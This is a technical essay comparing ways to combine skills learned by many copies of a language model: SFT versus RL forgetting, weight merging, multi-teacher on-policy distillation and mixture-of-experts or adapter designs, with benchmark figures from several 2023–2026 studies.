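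Logic was the last stage, so no later training could have overwritten it, and ordinary forgetting can't explain its collapse either. SFT on logic alone raised the logic score to 35.0, but SFT on mathematics alone lowered it to 15.0 and SFT on science alone to 10.0. The earlier stages seem to have done damage that the logic stage could not repair. This looks more like a loss of plasticity, though a shallow fault, such as answers running past the length limit, could produce the same score.

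The SFT and RL runs in the experiment differed in more than their loss functions. They mostly used different datasets, and the SFT learning rate was more than three times as high. SFT also improved performance in every domain when the model learned all four at once, so imitation is much less of a problem for a collective that can pool its records and train on them together.

### Whether smaller updates explain the difference

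The average SFT update was about 250 times as long as the average RL update, with a length of 7.4 compared with 0.03. The cosine similarity between two domains' updates was about 0.1 or more in absolute value for SFT and about 0.00001 for RL. Two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00003, so the RL updates were about as unrelated as random directions.

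Cosine similarity alone doesn't show whether tasks hurt each other. Updates that point the same way can help each other, and only some pairs of SFT updates, such as those for mathematics and code, pointed in opposite directions. Unrelated updates don't rule out transfer either, since RL on mathematics alone raised the science score by 7.6 points.

The size of the weight change could still account for much of the difference, because damage to an already learned task grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move. But some results suggest that size isn't the whole explanation. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, measures of weight change accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. When Chen and colleagues reduced the learning rate for SFT, the model forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

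The third result, from *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is that the effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size. Moving an SFT specialist's weights in a random direction hardly changed its performance, but moving them equally far towards a merged model lowered it noticeably.

Ren and colleagues also separated two causes of RL's small updates. On mathematics, the update to an 8-billion-weight Llama model had a length of 6.50 after SFT on existing data, 2.36 after SFT on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 after RL. Training on the model's own answers cut the length to roughly a third, and changing the training objective from SFT to RL cut it to roughly a third again.

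RL's objective reduces interference because its gradient shrinks as the model masters a task. If a proportion $p$ of the answers are right, the average size of GRPO's advantages in a large group is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 1 when half are right and 0.2 when 99% are. SFT keeps changing the model until it reproduces the teacher's wording, even if its answers are already correct.

Sparse updates are a less convincing explanation. Zhu and colleagues report that RL changed only about 20% of the weights by more than 0.00001, compared with 93% for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their own RL runs to bfloat16, a number format that rounds very small changes to zero. When they used a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse and the models performed just as well.

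### Merging specialists trained with RL

If RL updates rarely interfere with each other, a developer could train a separate specialist for each task in parallel, then add their task vectors together. Zhu and colleagues call this Parallel-RL. They tested it with full fine-tuning on two model sizes and six benchmarks from the same four domains. The table shows the average change from the starting model, in points.

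| | 1.5B, SFT | 1.5B, RL | 7B, SFT | 7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, each at its own task | +5.5 | +9.3 | +3.8 | +6.5 |
| One model, all tasks at once | +5.2 | +8.9 | +4.7 | +5.6 |
| One model, in stages | −8.3 | +10.2 | −11.7 | +7.5 |
| Specialists merged by addition | −9.2 | +6.6 | −16.4 | +3.3 |
| Specialists merged with TIES | not reported | +8.0 | not reported | +5.1 |
| Merged by addition, then a little more RL | not reported | +10.7 | not reported | +8.0 |

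Zhu and colleagues report that simple addition preserved about 95% of the RL specialists' scores, but the 7-billion-weight starting model already reaches 90% of those scores without any RL training. The recovery rate, which is the share of the specialists' gains that the merged model keeps, is 71% for the smaller model and only 52% for the larger one. TIES raises it to 87% and 79%, which is good for a merge of four specialists but still a real loss.

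The best version adds a short round of RL after the merge, on a sample equal to 5% of the original training data. This extra round more than restored the specialists' gains, so the merge can't have destroyed much that was hard to relearn. But the extra round also reintroduces joint training, and the specialists in the comparison didn't get any extra training.

Leaving out one task vector at a time reveals some interference that doesn't show in the averages. Without the code vector, the smaller merged model scored 13.1 on code, down from the starting model's 15.0, and the larger one scored 33.9, down from 36.5. The other three vectors together had therefore made both models slightly worse at code.

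Some pairs of RL tasks interfere more clearly. When Zhu and colleagues merged a specialist in games such as Sudoku and mazes with one in mathematics, performance fell by 4.0% on mathematics and 6.0% on the games. Merging the games specialist with the code specialist caused similar losses. They also found that more varied attempts during training improved the mathematics specialist, but beyond a certain point made the merged model worse. A developer who tunes each specialist separately would miss this, as with the overtrained specialists in Horoi and colleagues' experiments.

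Ren and colleagues compared merging after SFT with merging after RL on five tasks: mathematics, code, following instructions, logic puzzles and ranking documents. They merged two specialists at a time. With TIES, RL specialists lost 7.1% of their average score and SFT specialists lost 23%. The SFT figure is recalculated from the five task scores, because the paper's figure of 19% relies on an average for the unmerged SFT specialists that is too low. With plain averaging, the loss was 17% for RL and, after the same correction, 26% for SFT.

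RL's advantage also appeared with two other RL algorithms, and on three of the tasks with models of 3 and 24 billion weights. The main exception to the good results was logic puzzles, where even the RL specialists lost 24% of their score when merged with TIES and 56% when merged by plain averaging.

Ren and colleagues also trained specialists with RL on only correct answers, and these lost more performance when merged than ordinary RL specialists did. This doesn't contradict the finding that on-policy data alone prevents most forgetting. Learning from wrong answers as well makes the gradient less noisy, and merging may be more sensitive to that noise than forgetting is.

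### How far the advantage extends

Four or five tasks are very few for a collective. If RL updates stayed perpendicular, the length of their sum would grow with the square root of their number. It would then take about 60,000 RL updates to move the weights as far as one SFT update with Zhu and colleagues' lengths, but only about 70 with Ren and colleagues' lengths for mathematics. Neither estimate accounts for the collisions that occurred even among a few tasks. NVIDIA also reported drift as it added more training environments, which suggests that the damage builds up. The forgetting experiments used language models with at most 8 billion weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that the behaviour of the largest models remains unknown.

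RL is also a poor way to teach anything the model would almost never produce by itself. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a group of 16 attempts has a 98% chance of containing no success, in which case the model learns nothing from it. In a simple simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model did at the start.

New facts are the extreme case, because a model guessing a client's ten-digit phone number would need about ten billion attempts to get it right once, while a single SFT example contains the whole number. The gains on MMLU don't show that RL can teach such facts, because MMLU questions offer four answers, so a guess is right a quarter of the time.

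Staying close to the starting model doesn't solve this problem. If a proportion $p$ of the starting model's answers are right, a model that is always right must have a KL divergence of at least $-\ln p$ from the starting model. This minimum is 0.69 for the tax question, which the starting model already got right half the time, but 23 for the phone number. A collective can use RL to improve skills its copies already partly have, but for a new regulation or a client's unusual requirements, it has to show the model the answer, either in training examples or in the prompt each time it is needed.

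## Distilling specialists into one model

In on-policy distillation, a model learns from its own answers, as in RL, but gets feedback on each token, as in SFT, instead of one score for the whole answer. The feedback comes from a teacher model. In 2026, several developers made this the last stage in training a large language model, with a different teacher for each kind of work. Nemotron-Cascade 2, for instance, regained lost skills by using saved versions of the same model as teachers. In a collective, the teachers could be copies of the model that have specialised in different jobs.

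### One student and many teachers

The developer first trains a specialist for each domain, starting from the same model every time. The student, usually another copy of that model, then learns from all of them in a loop:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt from one of the domains.
2. The specialist for that domain reads the answer and computes, at each position, the probability it would have given to every possible next token.
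3. A training step moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

With $\pi_\theta$ for the student, $\pi_k$ for the specialist in domain $k$ and $w_k$ for the weight of that domain, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim k,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_k(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. Each prompt has only one teacher, so the specialists never have to agree with one another. The system needs to know a prompt's domain only during training. Afterwards, one set of weights answers everything.

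This KL divergence puts the student's distribution first, while ordinary distillation puts the teacher's first. The order matters when the student can't match its teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives 49.5% probability to each of two good next words and 1% to a bad one. Student A gives 98% to one good word and 1% to each of the other two, while student B gives a third to each word.

| | Student A | Student B |
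|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL (teacher first) | 1.59 | 0.36 |
| Reverse KL (student first) | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Ordinary KL favours B, which covers both good words but picks the bad one a third of the time. Reverse KL instead favours A, which has dropped a good word but is almost always right. Losing that word is acceptable for most jobs, because they need only one reliable way of doing the work.

However, reverse KL gives a weak signal about tokens the student rarely uses. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token. If $p$ is the student's probability for a token, $q$ is the teacher's and $D$ is the total reverse KL divergence, the gradient with respect to that score is $p-q$ for ordinary KL and $p\,(\ln(p/q)-D)$ for reverse KL. If there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 90% while the student gives it 0.01%, the gradient for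 that token is −0.9 with ordinary KL and −0.0011 with reverse KL. The push towards the teacher's token is about 800 times weaker with reverse KL, so a student learns slowly from a specialist whose choices it gives very low probability.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers because mistakes accumulate. A student trained on a specialist's answers sees only situations that the specialist gets into. If it has a 1% chance of straying from the specialist's usual path at each token, it has a 37% chance of still being on that path after 100 tokens and less than a 1% chance after 500. On-policy distillation gives the student feedback in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. It also keeps the data on-policy, which reduced forgetting in the comparisons of SFT and RL.

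Distillation can also pass on facts that RL can't, such as a client's phone number. A specialist that has learned the number can correct the student's first digit immediately, and the second once the student gets the first right.

### DeepSeek-V4 and Solar Open 2

DeepSeek trained the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4 with mixed RL, a single RL stage on prompts from many domains. For DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights, it replaced this stage entirely with on-policy distillation (DeepSeek, 2026). One student model learned from more than ten specialists, in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. Each specialist had gone through SFT and then RL in its own domain. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, because the finished model lets users choose how long it thinks.

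DeepSeek claims that this method largely avoids the drop in performance that often follows weight merging or mixed RL, but it gives no comparison of the three methods to support this. The report is therefore good evidence of what a leading developer chose, but not of how much the choice helped.

DeepSeek computes the divergence at each position over the whole vocabulary. Earlier projects often estimated it from the single token that the student generated, which takes little compute but is noisy, and DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable.

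Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar final stage for a Korean model with 250 billion weights. Its twelve specialists cover reasoning (mathematics, science and code), agent work (such as software repair, web search and office tasks) and conduct (such as following instructions, safety and knowing when not to answer). The loss contains only the student's divergence from the specialist, with no reward for correct answers, so distillation needs one answer per prompt instead of the group that GRPO uses. Compared with groups of 16, the same amount of text generation covers 16 times as many prompts. Upstage accepts that without a reward the student has less chance of outperforming its teachers.

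The main practical difficulty is storing the teachers. At two bytes per weight, twelve models of this size take up 6 terabytes, far more than the training chips' memory can hold. Upstage keeps one teacher on the chips and copies of all twelve in ordinary memory, and it sorts the prompts by teacher so that it rarely has to swap teachers. Adding teachers doesn't increase their total computation, because only one teacher processes each answer.

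The teachers' output is also very large. Solar Open 2 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, so the teacher's probabilities for one small batch would fill about 26 gigabytes. Instead, the teacher sends the 4,096 numbers that its last layer produces at each position, and the student's chips compute the probabilities from these. DeepSeek does the same and loads its teachers from central storage as needed.

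A thousand full-size specialists would take up 500 terabytes, which a large developer could manage. A million would take up 500 petabytes, so a very large collective would probably have to group its copies by field first. Neither developer's account of the method includes the separate specialists' scores, so readers can't use these accounts to calculate a recovery rate for either model.

### Plain distillation can do worse than merging

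Two studies of smaller models do compare the methods. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on a mixture of mathematics, code and instructions, then used RL to turn three copies into specialists, one for each domain. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) used an internal model from the video company Kuaishou, based on a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. They trained six specialists, each with large-scale SFT followed by RL. The specialists covered instruction following, perception of images and videos, business tasks that require tools, business understanding, general reasoning and reasoning about the company's own domain.

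| | Three specialists, 3B | Six specialists, 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, average score | 25.67 | 70.10 |
| Specialists, each at its own job | 32.35 | 73.67 |
| **Recovery rate of the combined model** | | |
| Plain averaging of weights | 32.9% | 24.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 71.7% | 37.1% |
| TIES | not reported | 42.3% |
| Mixed RL | 49.3% | not reported |
| Plain multi-teacher distillation | 35.6% | 30.0% |
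| Each study's full recipe | 83.4% | 97.0% |

Plain distillation from several teachers did worse than task arithmetic in both studies, and in the smaller model it also did worse than mixed RL. DeepSeek's claim therefore can't hold for every version of the method. The full distillation recipes did much better than merging, so how a developer distills the specialists matters more than the decision to use distillation.

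Distilling on the student's own answers worked only a little better than distilling on the specialists' answers. Liang and colleagues found that the student recovered 30.0% of the gain with plain on-policy distillation, which uses the student's own answers, and 24.2% when the specialists wrote the answers. Ordinary SFT on the specialists' correct answers recovered 10.7%.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much of the loss came from distillation itself and how much came from combining teachers. They trained three students with one teacher each and tested each student in its own domain. Together these students recovered 88.0% of the specialists' gain. Most of the loss in the plain method therefore came from distilling three teachers into one set of weights, even though every prompt went to the right teacher.

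### Unequal shares of the training

The shared student fell furthest behind the single-teacher student in following instructions, where it scored 6.2 points lower, compared with 1.9 points lower in mathematics. To check whether disagreement between the teachers explained the gap, Gao and colleagues had all three specialists score the tokens that the student wrote. The highest and lowest probabilities that the specialists gave a token differed by a factor of more than 2.7 on only 0.62% of the tokens. Leaving the tokens with the largest differences out of the loss made the student slightly worse.

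This makes direct disagreement between teachers an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out interference. Even if two teachers agree on every word of a mathematical answer, training on instruction following can change weights that the model needs for mathematics. Measuring that effect would require comparing gradients, as in the studies of joint training.

Gao and colleagues instead found three imbalances in the training. The largest was in the number of tokens. The loss was an average over all tokens, so long answers counted for more. Answers in mathematics and code were about 10,500 tokens long, while answers to instruction prompts averaged 409. Instruction prompts made up 20.3% of the prompts but supplied only 0.99% of the tokens. To correct this, they weighted the tokens so that each domain contributed a third of the total weight, which made each instruction token count about 48 times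 as much as a mathematics token. The average score rose by 1.17 points, almost entirely because of better instruction-following.

The second imbalance was in the size of the rewards. Their version of the method treats the gap between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities as a reward at each token. These rewards shrink as the student approaches a teacher, faster for some teachers than for others. When the teachers had equal shares of the tokens, the instruction teacher's share of the total training signal fell from 49% to about 9% within 25 steps.

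Gao and colleagues gave more weight to the domains where the student was furthest behind, which added 0.72 points. When they scaled up the small rewards instead, training collapsed at step 74. Small rewards mean that the student has nearly caught up, so scaling them up gives more and more training to the domain that needs it least.

The last imbalance came from outdated rewards. To save time, developers often generate a large batch of answers and make several updates from it, but after the first update the rewards still reflect the student's old probabilities. Recomputing the student's part of the reward before every update added 0.81 points and took no measurable extra time, because the teacher's part stays the same.

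These corrections account for only part of the rise from 35.6% to 83.4%. Gao and colleagues also switched to generating four times as many answers at once and making four updates from them. This change alone improved plain distillation by 1.23 points, more than a third of the total improvement, and its recovery rate in the new setting was about 54%.

### When specialists have moved far from the student

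RL alone usually keeps specialists close to the starting model, which may explain why task arithmetic worked so well on Gao and colleagues' three specialists. The six specialists in Liang and colleagues' study had moved further from their starting model, and merging them recovered less than half of the gain. Plain distillation left the student worse than the starting model at business tasks that use tools. Adding a version of Gao and colleagues' token balancing raised the recovery rate from 30.0% to 69.2%. The best earlier method, which also starts from a merged model, reached 79.8%.

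The recipe by Liang and colleagues has a main stage, which recovered 91.3%, and a short repair stage. The table shows how changing one ingredient at a time affected the main stage.

| Change to the main stage | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Start from the original model instead of a merged one | 71.4% |
| Use random prompts | 77.4% |
| Don't repeat failed prompts | 85.3% |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 60.7% |
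| Ignore the less likely tokens | 74.3% |
| Remove the frozen copy as an extra teacher | 60.8% |

The student starts from the plain average of the original model and all six specialists. This average performs poorly as a final model, but its likely next tokens are closer to the specialists' than the original model's are. In general reasoning, averaging raised the overlap between the student's and the specialist's 32 most likely tokens from about 22 to 24. This small change came with a large improvement in learning, which is consistent with reverse KL doing little to promote tokens to which the student assigns low probability.

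For training, Liang and colleagues picked prompts that the specialist got right and the original model got wrong. For open-ended work such as describing a picture, they picked those where the two models' answers differed most in quality. After the first quarter of training, they repeated the prompts that the student failed until it solved them. Training on random prompts lowered the loss further and brought the student's likely tokens closer to the specialists', but the recovery rate was 13.9 points lower, so choosing a run by training loss alone would have meant choosing the worse one. The student and the specialists probably agreed on most random prompts already.

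The recipe averages the loss within each answer, then over each teacher's prompts, and then over the teachers, so that long answers don't dominate training. If the six domains supplied equal numbers of prompts, the two with the longest answers would provide about 60% of the tokens. When Liang and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead, long answers gave business tasks with tools the largest share of the training, but the model still scored lower on those tasks than the starting model.

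To save computation, the recipe compares probabilities individually only for the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and adds up all the others into a single remainder. If the student gives 30% to tokens outside the teacher's list and the teacher gives them 1%, the remainder adds $0.3 \ln 30$, or about 1.0, to the loss. Without the remainder, the loss would not directly penalize the student for moving probability to unlikely tokens.

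Finally, a frozen copy of the merged starting point acts as a seventh teacher on prompts that the original model could already solve, which limits how far the student drifts. The student's KL divergence from the starting point levelled off at about 0.12 with this teacher but rose past 0.3 without it. Removing this teacher did almost as much damage as averaging over all tokens, so a student that drifts too far can lose much of what it should learn from the specialists.

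After the main stage, general reasoning still lagged well behind its specialist. More of the same training hardly helped, so Liang and colleagues averaged the student's weights with those of the reasoning specialist and trained for 10 more steps. The averaging had moved the student away from the specialist in the company's domain, so they brought that specialist back as a teacher too. For the other domains, the student learned from a frozen copy of itself. General reasoning rose from 76.8 to 78.9, while business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by almost a point. When they left out the domain specialist, the overall recovery rate was 85.0% instead of 97.0%. Interference was still present at the end, and the repair worked because the developers knew which skill it would put at risk.

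The 97.0% figure needs some caution because the student beat the perception specialist by 1.3 points, which offsets shortfalls in other domains. Over the other five domains, the student recovered 90% of the gain. The specialists' average gain was also small, at 3.57 points, so a difference of 10 percentage points in recovery is about a third of a point on the tests.

Outsiders can't check most of these scores. Four of the six domains have only internal tests, which Liang and colleagues don't disclose, and instruction-following has a mix of internal and public tests. They also tested the recipe in a fully open setup, using a model with 4 billion weights and five specialists. The recovery rate there was 97.5%, compared with 94.1% for the best earlier method. This result supports the recipe, but the recipe's advantage looks much smaller here.

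### Whether RL or SFT makes better teachers

If distant specialists are harder to learn from, the way a developer trains them should matter even when their scores are equal. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIN4MERGE*, tested this with a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on three tasks: operating phone apps, solving geometry problems with diagrams, and finding a described item on a screen. For each task, they trained one teacher with SFT and another with RL, then distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the starting model.

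| | Phone apps | Geometry | Finding items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 79.7 | 65.2 |
| SFT teacher | 22.8 | 88.5 | 68.2 |
| Student of the SFT teacher | 19.9 | 90.7 | 70.4 |
| RL teacher | 23.4 | 84.2 | 67.7 |
| Student of the RL teacher | 24.2 | 91.5 | 71.2 |

The RL teacher produced the better student each time, even in geometry, where it scored more than 4 points lower than the SFT teacher. The RL teachers' weights had also moved less from the starting model. With RL teachers, the student's most likely tokens either matched the teacher's more closely throughout or came to match them faster at first. The finding that RL specialists merge better probably has the same explanation.

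The evidence is only suggestive because the differences are small. The largest gap was on the phone tasks, where the student of the RL teacher succeeded 15 more times in 351 attempts. Huang and colleagues also picked each student's best version by its test score, which makes both groups look somewhat better than they are. In geometry and finding items, students gained much more than their teachers had, so some of the improvement must have come from the distillation process itself rather than from copying.

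Huang and colleagues then trained one student from three RL teachers and another from three SFT teachers. The RL student averaged 60.0 and the SFT student 59.0. Their recovery rates, 138% and 85%, differ far more than their scores because the RL teachers had gained less. The SFT student's rate would also have exceeded 100% if it had been measured against the RL teachers' gain.

This is a reason for a collective to let its copies learn from rewards where possible. But copies that have to learn new facts or unusual requirements by imitation may move further from the shared model, and plain distillation and merging work worst on such specialists.

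### Outside the trained material

All of these recovery rates come from tests in the specialists' own fields. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested related skills that had not been trained. They started with a very small model pretrained on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. They trained a copy with RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, then used it to teach a student on the same range. The student gained 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on that range but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17 operations, so it did not fully learn the teacher's ability to generalize to longer problems.

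The main experiments used a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and RL specialists for three sets of math problems of different difficulty. The distilled students nearly matched their teachers on two easier tests similar to the training material. On three harder competition tests, the students with two or three teachers averaged about 68 points, 14.07% below the starting model's score of about 79.

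The specialists had already lost 11.4 points on the harder tests, and these students lost 11.2. The loss therefore probably began with the specialists' narrow training, and pooling them added little further harm. Mixed RL on the same problems lost 15.7 points, so distillation was the better way to combine these specialists.

The way Wang and colleagues sorted the tests also makes the result look somewhat worse. They counted a test as close to the trained material if every RL specialist kept more than 97% of the starting model's score on it. So on every test in the other group, at least one specialist had lost 3% or more of that score. The combined model also pooled three kinds of mathematics, so the 14.07% figure doesn't measure interference between dissimilar tasks.

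A stronger teacher removed most of the loss. When a Qwen model with 32 billion weights taught the smaller one, the student reached 99.3% of the teacher's score on the easier tests. The teacher was generally better than the student at the harder tests too, but the student still ended 3.7% below its own starting point on them, because even a good teacher can't pass on skills that the training prompts never call for.

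Wang and colleagues got better results by broadening the prompts. They kept the large teacher but replaced 10% of the simple word problems with problems from OpenR1, a broader collection. The student then beat its starting model on all five tests, matched the teacher on two of the three harder ones and beat the teacher on the third. It is encouraging that a small share of varied problems was enough. However, the experiment had only one teacher, and on two of the harder tests a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, which is an easier standard than average accuracy.

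Other experiments tested models on tasks that combine two skills. Such tasks matter in ordinary work; a contract for a software project, for instance, requires knowledge of both law and code. Wang and colleagues used stronger outside models as teachers to distill two skills into one student, then tested the student on tasks that need both.

| Combined task | Starting model | Student | Mixed RL | Best teacher |
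|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software (code and tool use) | 6.6 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Coding questions about long texts (code and long documents) | 44.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 |

A third pair, mathematics and long documents, had two combined tests. The student improved from 55.4 to 60.6 on one and fell from 50.9 to 49.8 on the other. Across the three pairs, students scored 18–24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks but came within about 5% of the teachers on the separate skills.

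Most of this is a gain the student failed to make, since it fell below its starting model on only one of the four combined tests. On coding questions about long texts, the student trained on both skills scored 44.0, compared with 42.0 for the one trained on code alone and 40.0 for the one trained on long documents alone, so pooling did no harm there. But having both skills didn't make the student good at using them together, and a recovery rate based on separate tests doesn't measure this.

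Distillation isn't always better than mixed RL. In a simple arithmetic experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small network on two operations and tested it on sequences that combined them. Distilled students levelled off at 80–90% accuracy, and mixed RL eventually overtook them. RL scores answers by whether they are correct, while a distilled student only learns to copy its teachers, including their mistakes. The language-model comparisons involved little tuning of either method, so more careful tuning might change the ranking.

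The largest student model in Wang and colleagues' main experiments had 8 billion weights. They also ran a smaller trial on a student with 235 billion weights, and still did not consider the problem minor.

A collective of copies of the best available model has no stronger teacher, but it can broaden the prompts and use its starting model as an additional teacher. Wang and colleagues tried this with a student that had learned simple word problems from an RL specialist. They mixed in coding prompts, on which the student learned to match the starting model. Scores improved on five of eight tests outside the trained material. On the 2025 AIME competition, the average over eight attempts rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the starting model's 65.8%, while accuracy on the word problems fell by only 0.18 points. Liang and colleagues' frozen copy works similarly. In both cases, part of the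 training preserves the student's original behavior, and the developer has to decide which old skills the extra prompts should cover.

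## Keeping lessons in separate parts of one system

Joint training, merging and distillation all put every lesson into the same weights. A developer can instead give each lesson its own weights, so that training on tax filings doesn't change the weights the system uses for code. The system can then answer correctly for two shops with opposite returns policies, as long as it knows which shop a message is for.

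### A small adapter for each task

In the simplest design, every copy keeps the same frozen model and trains only a small adapter for its own task. In a language model this is often a LoRA adapter. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

With 16 columns in $B$ and 16 rows in $A$, the adapter has 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, and the system switches tasks by loading a different pair.

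All tasks share the frozen main weights, and each task has its own adapter, so tasks can interfere only in the component that chooses which adapter to load.

*Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested such a system, called SKILL, on 102 image-classification tasks with 5,033 classes in total. The tasks ranged from flower species to chest X-rays. Every agent started with the same frozen network of 22.9 million weights. For each task, an agent trained a new final layer and a set of biases, which are single numbers added to the outputs of the network's units. It sent these to all the other agents, along with a summary of the task's image features. After the exchange, all the agents were identical. Given a new picture, an agent found the task whose summary was closest to the picture's features and loaded that task's final layer and biases.

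Average accuracy was 81.6% with the right module loaded. It fell to 72.1% when the agent had to identify the task itself, which it did correctly 87.1% of the time. EWC, which trained one network on the tasks in sequence, ended at 8.9%, even though Ge and colleagues specified which task each picture belonged to.

Freezing the shared network guarantees that a module performs as well after 101 further tasks as it did at first, but it also limits what the module can learn. On pictures of simulated objects, which differ greatly from the photographs used to train the network, a new final layer alone reached 48.7% accuracy. Adding the biases raised this to 73.7%. Across all tasks, training with the biases took about 90 times as much computation, because the gradient has to pass through the whole frozen network to reach them.

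### What the speed-up of 101.5 measures

USC Viterbi, the engineering school where Ge and colleagues worked, reported that 102 agents that each learn one task and then share it finish 101.5 times as fast as a single agent that learns all 102 tasks in turn. The speed-up is slightly below the maximum of 102 because the agents also need time to communicate and combine what they learned. Ge and colleagues calculated such speed-ups from the number of arithmetic operations, counting each transmitted byte as 1,000 operations, and did not measure how long the agents actually took.

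The speed-up factor doesn't measure how much the agents learned or kept. Ge and colleagues also built a parallel version of SupSup, a method that learns a mask for each task, and compared it with their own system using 51 agents with two tasks each. The parallel SupSup also had an almost perfect speed-up, but its accuracy was only 56.2%, even when it was given the right task. The speed-up also doesn't mean less computation, since 102 machines together do roughly the work that one machine would have done in sequence. It does show that sharing small modules takes almost no time compared with training them.

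### Choosing parts for each token

A mixture-of-experts network separates its weights more finely. Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention part and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feedforward part with many smaller ones, called experts. A router, usually a single matrix $W_r$, scores the experts for each token $x$, turns the scores into probabilities and uses only the top $k$:

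$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_r x), \qquad y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

If four experts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and $k = 2$, the output is $0.5\,E_1(x) + 0.3\,E_2(x)$. The other two experts are not run on this token, and training on it doesn't change them. If legal tokens and code tokens always went to different experts, training on one kind would not change the experts used for the other.

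But all tasks share the attention layers and the router, and a change in the router can damage a skill even if its expert stays the same. Suppose a legal token scores 2.0 for expert A and 1.9 for expert B, and only the top expert runs. Training on code then raises B's scores for many tokens, and its score for this one rises to 2.1. The token now goes to B, which has never trained on law, while A still has the legal skill but no longer receives the token.

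Routers also don't normally divide the work by subject. In Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, the experts of a standard model specialised in things like prepositions and punctuation, which occur in contracts and code comments alike. One reason is the load-balancing loss, which developers add so that all experts get used:

$$L_{\text{LB}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With four experts and each token going to one of them ($k = 1$), the loss is 1 if the tokens are split evenly and 4 if the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1. When developers compute the loss on a few documents at a time, it pushes the router to spread the tokens of a single contract across all the experts.

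EMO, the model Wang and colleagues propose, has 128 experts in each layer. One is always active, and the router picks which others to use. For each training document, the system averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens and restricts those tokens to a pool of the highest-scoring experts. The pool's size varies at random. The load-balancing loss covers many documents at once, so different documents can use different experts. The developer doesn't have to label the documents by subject.

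To test the separation, Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject and deleted the rest. A standard model's score fell by about 10 percentage points, while EMO's fell by about 1. With all its experts, EMO scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard model on four of five groups of tests and slightly higher on the fifth. The deletion results are good evidence that the skill needed for a subject can sit in a small part of a network. But deleting experts doesn't test the effect of further training, and training on one subject could still change the shared attention parts and the router.

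### Modules trained apart and joined later

Developers can also decide the division in advance. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, made three copies of a Llama model with 7 billion weights and trained them separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then combined the specialists in three steps:

1. Put the feedforward parts of the three specialists and the original model side by side, as four experts in each layer.
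2. Average all the other weights, including attention.
3. Add a router and train the joined model on all the data together.

The joined model averaged 47.9 across the tests, compared with 44.5 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. Freezing the experts during the last step made almost no difference, so that step mainly trained the router and repaired the averaged attention weights.

The router was also where the tasks interfered most visibly. Without a load-balancing loss, it hardly ever chose the code expert. An expert outside the top $k$ gets no gradient, so the router has little chance to learn that the expert would have been useful. In a short training run, adding the loss raised the score on a programming test from 19.5 to 27.4 but lowered the score on school mathematics from 34.6 to 29.8. Both skills were present in the experts, and the router's settings determined how much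 of each the model could use.

Branch-Train-MiX needs everyone's data in one place for its last step. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement for organisations that cannot share their data. Each organisation receives a public model and adds a second expert beside the public one in every layer. It trains only the new expert and one row of the router's matrix, while the attention parts and the public expert stay frozen. The developer then collects the experts and stacks the router rows to form one model.

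During training, each private expert learns only when it should be used instead of the public expert. If a token scores 1.0 for the public expert, 1.2 for the mathematics expert and 1.5 for the code expert, both private experts rank above the public one, but training never compared their scores with each other. Shi and colleagues subtract a small amount from each private expert's score, which reduces the number of tokens sent to a private expert by mistake but doesn't replace a direct comparison. They can also tune the router afterwards on public texts that resemble the private data.

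With seven private datasets, the joined model's recovery rate works out to about 91% over the five fields that had their own tests (mathematics, code, news, poetry and scientific papers). However, the model used 20 billion weights for each token, while each specialist had only 7 billion. In a smaller experiment with three private datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on the same data scored 46.3 with equal computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

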